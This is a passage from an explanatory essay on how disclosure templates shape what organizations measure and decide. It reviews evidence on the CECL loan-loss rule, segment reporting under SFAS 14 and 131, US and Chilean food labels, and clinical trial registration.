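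A newer study, *The Anticipatory Real Effects of Accounting Standard Change* (2026), avoids the pandemic by covering 2016 to 2020, when banks were building new systems but still reporting under the old rule. It compares banks with low loss reserves, which had the most to change, with similar banks that had higher reserves. The low-reserve banks slowed their lending, took on riskier loans and earned more from them. The study attributes this to better assessment of borrowers. The banks can't have been reacting to the new figures, because nobody had published any, but they might have been reacting to the prospect of them, since low-reserve banks also had the most reason to expect the new rule to reduce their capital. The higher earnings might also reflect the higher interest that riskier loans usually pay, at least until they default.

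### Managers rely less on share prices

Managers also learn about the economy from investors, and a disclosure rule can weaken that source. Binz, Lin and Phillips (2024), in *How Does Recognition of Forward-Looking Estimates Affect Learning about the Macroeconomy?*, find that banks lend more when the stock market values them highly relative to their assets, which suggests that managers take some guidance from the stock price. After CECL, the link between valuation and lending weakened by 0.245 standard deviations more at the adopting banks than at the others.

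Binz and colleagues propose two reasons why managers came to rely less on the share price. Managers may need it less because their own systems have improved, which would be a sign that the rules worked. Investors may also put less effort into predicting loan losses once banks publish their own predictions, so the price contains less that managers don't already know. Gelsomin found much the same shift from market valuation to internal figures and saw it as an improvement.

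The second reason would imply a loss, and Binz and colleagues have some evidence for it. Banks whose lending became less responsive to the share price also became less profitable. Responsiveness fell for long-term mortgages and consumer loans, whose losses depend heavily on the wider economy, a subject on which bankers have no particular advantage over investors. It did not fall for business loans, where Kim and colleagues found the gains in timeliness. The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile, because CECL may have led banks to learn more about individual borrowers but less from the market about the economy.

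Binz and colleagues acknowledge that managers and investors often react to the same news, so a link between prices and lending doesn't prove that one group learns from the other. Their result still holds when they use the smaller banks' adoption in 2023, well after the pandemic began. This evidence suggests that a rule can make an organization measure more and still leave its managers worse informed about some things.

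### Who benefits

A loss-forecasting system costs roughly the same to build whether it covers a thousand loans or a million. Suppose it costs $1 million a year and reduces losses by 0.01% of the value of the loans it covers. A bank with $50 billion in loans would save $5 million, well above the system's cost, while a bank with $500 million in loans would save only $50,000 and lose money on the system.

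The CECL results fit this pattern. Provisions generally improved more at banks that advertised more CECL jobs, and most at the large banks in that group. Kim and colleagues note that they can't fully separate investment from size. The differences between banks weaken when they divide the number of advertisements by employees or assets. Gelsomin similarly found that system purchases in other industries were concentrated in companies with many divisions, which had the most to coordinate, and in those with technology expertise on the board's audit committee.

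Small banks describe a different experience. Stein and Gullette (2026) wrote *CECL's true costs come into focus* for the American Bankers Association, which lobbies for banks. They complain of checklist-driven paperwork and say the amounts banks set aside for their main types of loan have hardly changed. A banker at one of the association's meetings called CECL "a lot more cost for no change in the end result". In the association's survey of community banks, 70% used outside vendors to run or help run the loss estimate, and 57% relied on outside economic forecasts.

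If that is typical, many small banks do little more than buy an estimate, document it and carry on as before. But an unchanged total is weak evidence that a bank learned nothing, because it might have studied its loans carefully and found that its old estimate was about right. Using a vendor doesn't rule out learning either. Kim and colleagues found consistent results among the large banks whether or not a bank disclosed relying on outside CECL services.

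Officials also disagree about CECL. At a FASB meeting in May 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said it "has not improved loss recognition or enhanced risk management", as Bloomberg Tax's *Banking Official Flags Costs of Loan Loss Accounting Overhaul* (2026) reports. For large banks, that claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence on provisions. Chris McGrath, chief accountant of the US credit union regulator, was more positive, according to America's Credit Unions' *Impact of CECL includes higher cost, complexity*. He said the rule had helped credit unions re-examine their losses and develop more robust analysis, though he wanted simpler options for the smallest. Kim and colleagues left open whether the small banks that adopted CECL in 2023 would see the same gains as the large ones.

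## Should a template ask for a standard figure or for what management already sees?

The loan-loss rule made banks calculate something new, and small banks complained about the cost. A regulator can avoid much of that cost by asking organizations to publish figures their managers already use. US accounting rule-makers have tried both approaches in deciding how a company with several businesses should report on each of them.

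### From industries to divisions

The first rule, SFAS 14 of 1976, used a standard category. A company had to report sales, operating profit and assets for each "industry segment", meaning a group of related products or services that it sold mainly to outside customers. It had to follow the same accounting rules as in its main accounts and divide shared operating costs among the segments, even if its managers never did so. But FASB let companies decide how broad an industry was. The magazine CFO reported in 2001 that FASB had found that about 75% of almost 7,000 public companies claimed to operate in a single industry between 1985 and 1991. Many probably did, but analysts complained that the rule let too many others claim this too.

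SFAS 131 replaced it in 1997 and uses what accountants call the management approach, taking its categories from the company's own organization. *Segment Reporting*, a release from the SEC, the US markets regulator, sets out the differences. A segment is now a part of the business whose results the "chief operating decision maker", often the chief executive, regularly reviews when allocating money and judging performance. A company generally has to report a segment separately if it makes up at least 10% of sales, profit or assets. The company must publish a profit figure for each of these segments, using whatever measure the decision maker sees, because the rule doesn't define profit. It reports most other items, such as depreciation, only if the decision maker sees them too.

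Suppose a company makes hand tools and lawn mowers and runs a chain of repair shops. Its chief executive gets a monthly report on each division's profit before $10 million of shared costs, such as warehouses. Under SFAS 14, the company could call everything "garden equipment" and report one segment. If it reported three segments instead, it would have to divide the shared costs among them, perhaps in proportion to sales.

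| $ million | Sales | Profit, SFAS 14 (one industry) | Profit, SFAS 14 (three industries) | Profit, SFAS 131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tools | 100 | – | 15 | 20 |
| Lawn mowers | 80 | – | 8 | 12 |
| Repair shops | 20 | – | −9 | −8 |
| Shared costs, not divided | – | – | – | −10 |
| Whole company | 200 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

*Basis for Conclusions in SFAS 131*, reprinted by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in 2006, gives FASB's reasons for the change. FASB thought a company shouldn't have to develop a separate profit measure just for disclosure, partly because reasonable ways of dividing shared costs can produce quite different profits. For example, a company can divide its pension costs by number of employees or by total salaries. FASB also argued that figures managers rely on are likely to be reliable, and that an auditor can check them against management reports or board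 minutes.

### What the new reports revealed

Herrmann and Thomas (2000), in *An Analysis of Segment Disclosures under SFAS No. 131 and SFAS No. 14*, found that more than two-thirds of the companies in their sample redefined their main segments when they adopted SFAS No. 131. Street, Nichols and Gray (2000), in *Segment Disclosures under SFAS No. 131*, compared large US companies' reports for 1997 and 1998. They found that segment figures had become more consistent with the rest of the annual report, including the section where managers discuss the year's results, but the practices of a "significant minority" still worried the researchers.

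The most informative comparison comes from *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (Berger and Hann, 2003). Companies had to restate earlier years under the new rule, SFAS 131, so Berger and Hann could compare two reports on the same company for the same year. Of 2,999 companies, 22% reported more than one line of business under the old rule, SFAS 14, and 40% did under SFAS 131. IBM went from one segment to seven. Because both reports cover the same year, a real change in the business is unlikely to explain the difference.

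Most of these companies probably hadn't started measuring anything new, because the rule required figures their top managers already reviewed. The figures were new to outsiders, although analysts seem to have known some of them. Even so, analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate for the companies whose segments had changed. Investors usually value companies with several businesses below comparable single-business companies. Companies that had hidden their extra businesses had escaped most of this discount, but after the change their discount was slightly larger than average.

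Some companies also changed their behaviour. A company can use one division's profits to support another, and investors often suspect that the money goes to weak businesses. Berger and Hann found that the more of these transfers the new rule exposed, the more a company reduced them in the year before its first report under the rule. Some of the reduction might have happened anyway, since a company with unusually large transfers in one year will often have smaller ones in the next. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Le, Oliver and Tan found that companies became less likely than a control group to buy other businesses after adopting SFAS 131. Both results look like the real effects that Kanodia and Sapra describe, in which managers act differently because outsiders can now see what the managers already knew.

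By contrast, the Financial Accounting Foundation, FASB's parent body, concluded in the 2013 summary of its review that SFAS 131 had not led to any significant changes in operating practices. The two findings may be compatible, because the people a review team consults may not notice a modest average effect across thousands of companies. On measurement, the IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 8 Operating Segments* (2013) found that the very similar international rule had cost companies little extra to implement, as one would expect if they mostly copied figures they already had.

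### What investors and managers lost

A reader can no longer assume that two companies mean the same thing by segment profit. If a rival with an identical hand-tool business shows its chief executive profit after shared costs, it will report $15 million while the first company reports $20 million. Pat McConnell, an analyst whose professional association had proposed the management approach, told CFO that the association's members had never imagined FASB would drop standard accounting definitions.

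Segments can also change whenever a company reorganizes. The telephone company SBC redefined its segments every year from 1998 to 2000, moving its directory business into a larger segment and then out again. Its directory advertising sales would have been hard to track over that period, even though each report may have accurately described how SBC was run at the time.

Managers may also have lost a source of information. Jayaraman and Wu (2019), in *Is Silence Golden?*, found that companies' investment followed their share prices less closely after SFAS 131, much as Binz and colleagues found for bank lending after the loan-loss rule. Jayaraman and Wu suggest that traders do less of their own research on demand and competition once a company publishes detailed sales figures, so managers can learn less from the price. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that reliance on the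 share price fell 18% more at companies that had to report more segments than at others. The drop was concentrated in companies with more informed trading beforehand and easier access to finance, which fits their explanation.

Better internal forecasts might explain the result for the banks, but they are a less plausible explanation for SFAS 131, which mostly required figures that managers already had. Closer supervision is still a possible explanation. If managers had been expanding too eagerly whenever their shares were expensive, investors who could see each division might have restrained them, and weaker reliance on the share price would then be an improvement.

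### Did companies rearrange their internal reports?

A company that must publish what its chief executive sees can publish less by showing her less. Suppose the garden company replaces its separate reports on mowers and repair shops with one on "mowers and service". The chief executive and readers of the published accounts would then see a combined profit of $4 million, but not the $8 million loss within it.

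Regulators suspected something like this. IAS Plus' *Implementation of a 'management approach' to segment definition* (2001) reports that Robert Bayless, a senior accountant at the SEC, said that year it was "difficult to believe" that decision makers reviewed as little detail as some companies disclosed. SEC staff sometimes ask for the internal reports, according to Morgan Lewis' *Financial Reporting and the Law* (2014), a note from a law firm. That check fails if a company has edited the reports. Later in 2014, an SEC accountant told companies to look beyond the reports the decision maker receives to other evidence, such as how they prepare budgets, according to another Morgan Lewis note (2014).

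Direct evidence that companies edited their internal reports is thin. The clearest admission came from Kevin Thompson, finance chief of the software company Red Hat, in the 2001 article in CFO. Red Hat's board had been receiving figures on website advertising, which employed two of the company's 650 staff and brought in 2% to 3% of revenue. Thompson felt obliged to report it as a segment and said he would "stop showing the board those numbers" to avoid doing so again. The board would have lost little without figures on such a small business, but a company could also withhold figures on an important division.

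*Hidden Figures*, by Cheng and Wang, offers broader but less direct evidence. They searched the reports of companies with several business segments from 2000 to 2020 for 17 items listed in SFAS 131. Companies left out a given item about half the time. They omitted a segment's depreciation 22% of the time and its spending on buildings and equipment 31% of the time, even though Cheng and Wang tried to exclude cases where the item didn't apply. These omissions are legitimate if the decision maker doesn't receive the figures.

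To find out whether the omissions mattered, Cheng and Wang matched each company with a portfolio of single-business companies in the same industries. When news affected an industry, the share prices of companies with many omissions took longer to respond than those of the matched portfolios. There was no such delay at companies with capable managers, strong boards or little to fear from competitors. This suggests that some of the other companies were leaving out information that investors needed. The delay can't show whether their managers were hiding the figures or had never looked at them, and only the second would be a failure of internal measurement.

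What counts as "seen" by a manager has also become less clear, because a chief executive with access to the company's database can look up almost anything, whether or not it appears in her monthly report.

### The 2023 revision

Investors kept asking for more detail on costs. FASB's *Improvements to Reportable Segment Disclosures* (2023) requires companies to disclose a segment's significant expenses if the decision maker regularly receives them and they are included in the reported profit measure. This applies even if the decision maker receives only a ratio from which the expense can easily be calculated. If a company discloses no expenses for a segment, it must explain what cost information the decision maker uses to manage that segment. The rule also covers companies with only one segment, which make up about a third of public companies. Netflix is one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Business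 Line Reporting Revamp Leaves Investors Wanting More*.

Christine Botosan was the only one of FASB's seven members to vote against the revision. About half the companies FASB's staff consulted had said it would not lead them to disclose any additional expenses. Some companies and audit firms had acknowledged that businesses might edit the decision maker's reports to get the disclosure they wanted. Botosan pointed out that a company could get around the rule more easily by reporting gross margin, which is sales minus the direct cost of the goods, as its segment profit. Expenses that gross margin excludes, such as advertising, would then stay private even if the chief executive saw them every month. This would harm internal measurement less than editing the reports, because only outsiders would lose information.

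Most companies first applied the revision in annual reports filed in 2025. Counting newly published expenses would show whether investors learned more, but testing Botosan's concern would require comparing internal reports from before and after the revision.

### When the published figure takes over

Asking for a standard figure carries the opposite risk, that managers will start using it for decisions it doesn't suit. The best-known argument that this happens is H. Thomas Johnson and Robert Kaplan's *Relevance Lost* (1987), a history of cost accounting in US companies.

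A hypothetical factory makes 8,000 standard locks and 2,000 custom locks a year. Each lock takes one hour of labour and costs $30 in labour and materials. The factory also spends $200,000 a year preparing its machines for new batches. It does this 20 times for standard locks and 80 times for custom ones, which it makes in small batches. The simplest method spreads the $200,000 over 10,000 labour hours and adds $20 to the cost of every lock. Charging each type for the preparation it requires adds $5 to a standard lock and $80 to a custom one.

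| Per lock | Price | Cost by labour hours | Profit | Cost by machine preparation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $45 | $50 | −$5 | $35 | $10 |
| Custom | $80 | $50 | $30 | $110 | −$30 |

The choice may not matter for the published accounts. If the factory has 800 standard and 200 custom locks unsold at year-end, its stock is worth $50,000 by either method, so an auditor would have no reason to object to the simple one. But managers who used the simple method's figures to set strategy might abandon the profitable lock and make more of the other.

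Johnson and Kaplan argue that US manufacturers had developed nearly all the costing methods of the 1980s by 1925, and that progress then stopped. Auditors needed a consistent value for stock, and before computers it was expensive to keep a second set of costs for managers, so managers used the costs prepared for auditors. By the time computers had made a second set affordable, accountants had learned to treat stock values as product costs.

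Other scholars questioned this history. In *Managing It All by Numbers*, Ezzamel, Hoskin and Macve (1990) doubt that early cost accounts were simply tools for efficient decisions, and trace them partly to the discipline and grading that graduates of the West Point military academy brought into industry. In *Cost Accounting, Controlling Labour and the Rise of Conglomerates*, Hopper and Armstrong (1991) attribute changes in costing more to employers' struggle to control workers than to the demands of outside reporting. Johnson also changed his mind, arguing in *Relevance Regained* (1992) that the main problem was managers' habit of running operations by accounting figures at all, which better product costs would not fix.

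These objections weaken the claim that financial reporting caused a decades-long decline, but they do less to weaken the idea that a convenient published figure can displace a better one. The reporting rules allowed the lock factory to make a second calculation, so the displacement depends on effort and habit. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, managers used their published average tax rate to judge new investments, which suggests that displacement still happens even though a second calculation now takes little effort.

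FASB had to choose between the two designs again when it wrote the 2023 revision. It considered requiring companies to disclose every significant expense within a segment's profit, whether or not the decision maker received it. Companies said this would force nearly all of them to disclose more. FASB rejected the idea partly because it would have to define each expense, and partly because companies might end up preparing figures that managers don't use. That is a good objection if the aim is to show investors how a company is run. It is much weaker if a regulator wants the company to learn something, because of the two designs, only a standard field can require managers to look beyond what they already see. Companies may still stretch the field's definition, as many apparently did with "industry". Under the management approach, a company that wants to avoid disclosure has to change its internal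 report, which can leave managers knowing less than before.

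## Did nutrition labels change what food companies measured and made?

A nutrition label is a standardized template. The government chooses the nutrients, units and layout, so a food company can't report only the numbers its managers already look at. Outsiders can check the figures by buying the food and analyzing it.

From 1973 the United States required nutrition labels only on foods with added nutrients or a nutrition claim. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 extended the requirement to nearly all packaged foods. The Food and Drug Administration's detailed rule, *Food Labeling* (1993), set out the required nutrients and a new format. Companies had until May 1994 to print the "Nutrition Facts" box. The act also restricted health claims such as "light", and many companies had to drop theirs.

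### Where the numbers come from

FDA doesn't prescribe how a company should find its numbers. Its *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998) recommends laboratory analysis of each nutrient. A company may instead use a database of earlier analyses, perhaps from a trade association, or calculate the values from its recipe with software that adds up the nutrients in the ingredients and allows for processing losses. A baker who puts 300 grams of sugar into 30 biscuits can declare 10 grams per biscuit without testing one, provided nothing else in the recipe contains sugar. She might still learn something from the calculation if she had never done it before.

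To check a label, FDA takes one packet from each of 12 randomly chosen shipping cases, mixes the contents and analyzes the mixture once. How far the result may differ from the label depends on the nutrient.

| Nutrient | Limit for the laboratory result | If the label gives 10 grams, it passes at |
|---|---|---|
| Calories, sugars, fat, sodium | At most 120% of the label | 12 grams or less |
| Naturally occurring protein, fibre, vitamins | At least 80% of the label | 8 grams or more |
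| Added protein, fibre, vitamins | At least 100% of the label | 10 grams or more |

FDA usually accepts labels that overstate nutrients such as fat or sugar by a reasonable amount. A company that is unsure of its sugar content can therefore comply by declaring a high figure, though it may lose customers. It can also declare a slightly low one. If a biscuit contains 10 grams of sugar, a label of 9 grams passes but a label of 8 fails, because 10 is 125% of 8 and the limit is 120%. A careful recipe calculation will often be accurate enough to comply.

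Rounding allows labels to differ even more from a food's actual contents. *Declaring Small Amounts of Nutrients and Dietary Ingredients on Nutrition Labels*, a note from the law firm OFW Law, gives the example of a food with 0.70 grams of saturated fat per serving. The rounding rule reduces this to 0.5 grams on the label, so the true amount is 40% above the declared amount, twice the permitted excess. In draft guidance, FDA recommended following the rounding rule and indicated that it might not enforce the limit in such cases.

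When FDA revised the nutrition label in 2016, it introduced a line for added sugars. A laboratory test can't verify that figure, because it can't distinguish the sugar a company adds to a yogurt from the same sugar already present in the fruit. The revision also required companies to keep records relating to declarations, according to The George Institute for Global Health (2024). This requirement comes closer to regulating internal measurement than the printed label does, because an inspector can ask how a company arrived at its figure.

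Independent tests suggest that packaged food labels are roughly right. *The Accuracy of Stated Energy Contents of Reduced-Energy, Commercially Prepared Foods* (Urban, Dallal and colleagues, 2010) found that 10 frozen supermarket meals contained on average 8% more calories than stated, compared with 18% more for 29 restaurant dishes. *Accuracy of Stated Energy Contents of Restaurant Foods* (Urban, McCrory and colleagues, 2011) found that the stated figures for 269 restaurant foods were accurate on average, but 19% of the items had at least 100 calories more than stated. Cooks who serve by eye will produce uneven portions even if someone analyzed the dish properly.

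These tests can expose a wrong figure, but they can't show whether a correct one was measured in a laboratory or calculated. Most studies of nutrition labels examine products, not company laboratories, so there is little evidence on measurement itself. *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies* (Moorman, Du and Mela, 2005) quotes a 1993 *Wall Street Journal* article about the food company Pillsbury. Pillsbury, which already had a sophisticated laboratory and its own nutrition staff, had begun "stepping up nutritional analysis" three years earlier when it saw regulation coming. Health Canada's *Guide to Developing Accurate Nutrient Values* describes a wider change in Canada, where suppliers must give nutrient information to the manufacturers who buy their ingredients, and many more companies and private laboratories now generate such data. Labelling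 rules therefore probably led to new measurement, but neither source shows how much, or whether managers used the results.

### Did American food become healthier?

*Unintended Nutrition Consequences* (Moorman, Ferraro and Huber, 2012), the best-known study of the 1990 act's effect on food, compared brands in 30 product categories with a control group of products the act did not cover. After the act, the taste of the regulated brands improved, but their nutritional quality fell relative to the control group, which was the opposite of what the act's supporters wanted.

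A relative fall can occur even when food becomes more nutritious. If regulated brands rose from 50 to 51 on some nutrition score while the controls rose from 50 to 54, the estimated effect would be −3. New brands, brands with small market shares, and brands in less healthy categories were exceptions to the general pattern. The first two exceptions are plausible because a new product has no loyal customers to upset with a changed recipe, and a company with few customers has less to lose.

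The result doesn't fit well with any of the three common expectations about templates. Even people who worry about distortion would expect companies to improve the nutrients on the label at the expense of taste, which isn't on it. But if most shoppers ignored the label or assumed that nutritious food tastes bad, companies had more to gain from improving taste than nutrition.

The restriction on health claims is another possible cause. A company that had advertised a low-fat soup as good for the heart might have lost the right to do so, and so had less reason to keep the fat low. Because the act introduced the nutrition box and the restriction together, comparing regulated with unregulated products can't separate their effects. Studies that rely on companies' own nutrient figures could also mistake better measurement for worse food. If a company had guessed its fat content too low, its published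 figure would rise when it started testing, even if the recipe stayed the same.

The journal *Marketing Science* published three responses and a reply as *Commentaries and Reply to "Unintended Nutrition Consequences"* (2012). Bradley looked further at the act's impact on nutrition, and Ratchford suggested further research on how companies respond to disclosure laws. Pappalardo asks in the title whether the unintended effects of marketing regulation are really unexpected, which is a fair question because the act made health claims harder to use.

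### Did small companies leave the market?

Companies paid for testing and new labels. Moorman and colleagues cite an estimate that changing 250,000 food labels cost the industry $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion, or about $5,600 to $9,200 per label. To see whether the act drove companies out of the market, they compared 49 food categories in US supermarkets with 55 nonfood categories.

| Average share of companies leaving a category | 1991–1993 | 1993–1995 | Change |
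|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 13.0% | 21.1% | +8.1 points |
| Nonfood | 8.8% | 19.5% | +10.7 points |

Exits rose slightly less in food than elsewhere, and the study found no overall effect of the act. But it found that companies with a small share of a category became more likely to leave relative to those with a large share. Large companies also got their products into more shops, without raising prices more than small ones did.

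The study's coefficients give reason for caution about the exits. They measure how strongly a large market share protected a company from leaving a category. After the act, this protection fell from 2.8 to 1.1 in food categories and from 36.1 to 2.2 in nonfood categories. The estimated effect of the act is the difference between these two changes, so it comes almost entirely from products that never carried a nutrition label. Moorman and colleagues got similar results from a much larger dataset, but it covered only 1993 and 1995, so it couldn't show earlier trends.

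If small companies did leave because of the act, some of those with the most to learn from testing their products left instead of testing them. That would resemble the loan-loss rule, where large banks had the most to gain from new forecasting systems. According to INFORMS's *Study Finds New Nutrition Labels Inadvertently Hurt Competition in Food Industry* (2005), a press release from the journal's publisher, the researchers suggested keeping large companies out of the drafting of such rules, or giving small ones equal access or more exemptions.

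### Trans fat

The trans fat line on the US label had a much clearer effect. Artificial trans fat forms when manufacturers partly harden vegetable oil, and it raises the risk of heart disease. From January 2006, the FDA required companies to list trans fat separately. In *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*, Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from several countries and found that labelling reduced the trans fat in products by 64.3% and sodium by 8.9%. They found no significant change in the calories, saturated fat or fibre in products, though few studies measured these.

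The trans fat figure comes from only three studies, and labels weren't the only pressure. Companies faced lawsuits over trans fat, and New York City began restricting it in restaurants in 2007. Still, the label gave manufacturers an unusually attractive target. Under the rounding rule, a product with less than 0.5 grams per serving could be labeled "0 g", which any shopper can understand. Manufacturers could often reach that target by switching oils, and few customers would mind the change.

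### Chile's warning labels

Chile's legislators concluded that the nutrient table on the back of a package was too complicated to help shoppers. Their Food Act of 2016 required a warning on the front of any packaged food that exceeded a threshold for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. In the first stage, the thresholds for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kcal per 100 grams. A cereal with 22.6 grams of sugar therefore had the same sugar warning as one with 40 grams, while a cereal with 22.4 grams had none.

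Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied 94 breakfast cereals that made up 94% of cereal revenue in their data. They compared the nutrient tables on the packages before and after the act, and used sales records from Walmart, which accounts for over 40% of Chile's supermarket sales. Sugar concentration fell by 11.5% and calorie concentration by 2.8%. Many cereals ended up just below the thresholds, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid a warning.

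Shoppers' response to the warnings gave companies a reason to avoid them. The researchers asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, how much sugar and how many calories they thought each cereal contained. Cereals that got a warning in Chile but that people had wrongly believed to be low in both lost 40% of their sales relative to cereals without a warning, and the loss lasted. When people already knew a cereal was high in sugar or calories, the drop was small and temporary.

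#### Recipes or paperwork?

The nutrient figures came from the packages, so a manufacturer at 23 grams could have switched to a more convenient database and printed 22.4 without changing its food. The best evidence that manufacturers didn't do this comes from a later study of many kinds of food, Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*. Virtually all yogurts above the thresholds came down below them, but manufacturers changed the composition of only 5% of the cookies that would have needed a warning. Lowering the printed figure without changing the food would be about as easy for a cookie as for a yogurt, but changing the recipe is harder for a cookie. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, while sugar also gives a cookie its bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble.

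The thresholds became stricter in 2018 and 2019. In the categories where reformulation was cheap, companies brought products to just below the first threshold and then to just below each later one. The government had announced all three stages at the outset, but most of these companies apparently made only the changes each stage required.

Across all food, Barahona and colleagues found that the sugar in shoppers' purchases fell from 27.3 to 24.9 grams per dollar spent, and calories fell from 488 to 457 per dollar, partly because shoppers chose different products and partly because companies changed their recipes. These totals come from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so they are weaker evidence than the pattern across categories. The Food Act also banned school sales of products with warnings and restricted advertising to children, which may have given companies further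 reasons to reformulate.

#### Where to draw the line

The cereal study also contains a model of how shoppers and companies react to each other, which the researchers used to separate the effects.

| What companies can change | Gain to shoppers from the warnings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% of what they spend on cereal |
| Prices only | 7% smaller than with no changes |
| Prices and recipes | 70% larger than with no changes |

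Cereals that shoppers consider tasty become healthier in the full version, but also more expensive, because the new recipes cost more to make.

The model suggests that anyone who sets a threshold, including lawmakers who write rules for AI developers, will do better with a lower one if companies respond by changing their products. If recipes never changed, the best threshold would be the one that gave shoppers the most information, by separating the sugary cereals from the rest. Suppose three cereals have 18, 26 and 34 grams of sugar. With a threshold of 25, the maker of the middle one only has to remove a gram to avoid the warning. At 20, it has to remove six, and may still think that worthwhile. At 10, all three makers might give up and accept the warning. In Barahona and colleagues' model, a planner who allows for companies' responses cuts sugar intake by an additional 38% and raises the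 gain to shoppers by 20%, compared with one who only tries to inform shoppers.

### Why the results differ

A company's decision to reformulate depends on the costs of a bad label and a new recipe. For example, a manufacturer might sell a million boxes a year and make 50 cents on each.

| Product | Sales lost if the label is bad | Profit lost | Yearly cost of a new recipe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
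| Cereal that people think is healthy | 20% | $100,000 | $60,000 | Change it |
| Cereal that people know is sugary | 5% | $25,000 | $60,000 | Keep it |
| Cookie that crumbles without sugar | 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 | Keep it |

The 1994 US nutrition label gave most companies little reason to change their products. It listed amounts with no cutoffs, so reducing sugar from 23 grams to 22 changed one digit on the back of the package. That could affect a sale only if a shopper turned the package over, compared it with another and cared about the difference. Chile's warning was on the front, and cutting a single gram could remove it. Trans fat was also just a line on the US label, but "0 g" worked as a cutoff, and many shoppers had heard that trans fat was dangerous.

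A cutoff for warnings doesn't help shoppers choose between products in a category if all of them are on the same side of it. In Chile, categories that made up 59% of spending had warnings on virtually all or virtually none of their products, and shoppers rarely switched from one category to another. Where products did differ, warnings had more effect if people didn't already know what was in the product. Sales of cereals with warnings fell by 26% relative to other cereals, but the relative drop was only 10% for soft drinks, whose sugar content people already knew.

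A label can be useful even if it doesn't lead companies to reformulate their products. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2021), a law review article, distinguishes disclosures that help people choose among existing products from those that push sellers to improve them. The 1994 box might have helped a diabetic shopper choose a suitable soup even if soup companies hadn't changed any recipes.

Chilean food companies were already printing nutrient tables before the warning labels arrived in 2016, so the warnings probably required little new measurement. They did give companies a reason to use the figures they already had, since a company that wants to stay just below the 22.5-gram sugar limit has to track sugar as it adjusts the recipe. The US act required far more new figures but gave companies much less reason to use them.

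## Did trial registries change which outcomes researchers measure and report?

A trial registry is a public database in which medical researchers describe what they plan to do in a trial. They have to fill in part of the entry near the start of the study, before they know how it will turn out. The entry includes the primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Unlike a nutrition label, which a food company fills in after it has made the food, the form is meant to restrict choices that researchers haven't made yet.

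The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and is run by the US National Library of Medicine. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, describe two rules that push researchers to use such registries. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required registration by the time the first patient enrolls as a condition of publication in many major medical journals. A 2007 US law covers most trials of FDA-regulated products, except the earliest small-scale ones. It gives researchers until 21 days after the first participant enrolls, so a trial can legally begin before it is registered. They must describe the design, the primary outcomes, the timetable and who can take part, but don't have to include a full plan for analyzing the data.

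The law sets a second deadline for reporting results. *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a guide from the law firm Foley & Lardner, says researchers generally have one year from the primary completion date, when they collect the last data on a primary outcome. They must report bad results as well as good ones, even if the product never reaches the market. For trials completed since January 2017, they must submit the protocol, a detailed plan of the trial, with the results.

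### Why researchers should name an outcome in advance

In a hypothetical trial, researchers test a sleeping pill that does nothing. They measure ten outcomes, such as minutes to fall asleep, number of awakenings and mood the next day. They call a difference between the pill and a placebo significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a useless pill would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

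Each outcome has a 0.95 chance of not being significant. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that none is significant is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the researchers have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Half of these flukes will favour the placebo, so the chance of at least one apparent benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

| Outcomes measured | Chance of any significant difference | Chance of an apparent benefit |
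|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

Real outcomes overlap, because someone who falls asleep sooner will probably sleep longer too, and this lowers the table's figures. But researchers also have choices that the table leaves out, such as excluding people who skipped their pills or comparing the groups after four weeks instead of eight. Trying several analyses or outcomes and reporting those that reach significance is called p-hacking. It needn't be dishonest, since a researcher can sincerely decide, after seeing the data, that awakenings were the best measure all along.

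Naming one primary outcome in advance brings the chance of a benefit appearing by luck on that outcome back to 2.5%. Researchers can still measure the other nine outcomes. But the registry entry has to be specific. If it lists only "sleep quality" and the trial uses three questionnaires on each of three dates, the researchers still have nine results to choose from.

### Fewer successful heart trials

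In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication.

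Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials might have looked successful.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. About 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo, so the later drugs did not face tougher comparisons. A shortage of promising new drugs also seems an unlikely explanation, since nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any new treatment to add a benefit. David Gordon, a director at the institute, made a similar point in Scientific American's *15-Year-Old "Transparency" Effort Seems to Curb Dubious Biomedical Findings*. He suggested that the early trials may have been "the proverbial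 low-hanging fruit", because far more people were dying of heart disease in the 1970s. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

A more serious problem is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry appeared before publication, even if the trial had started years earlier. In their list, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened.

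| Trials | Number | Found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Published before 2000, primary outcome was a physical measurement | 16 | 10 |
| Published before 2000, primary outcome was deaths or other clinical events | 14 | 7 |
| Published from 2000, first funded before 2000 | 18 | 1 |
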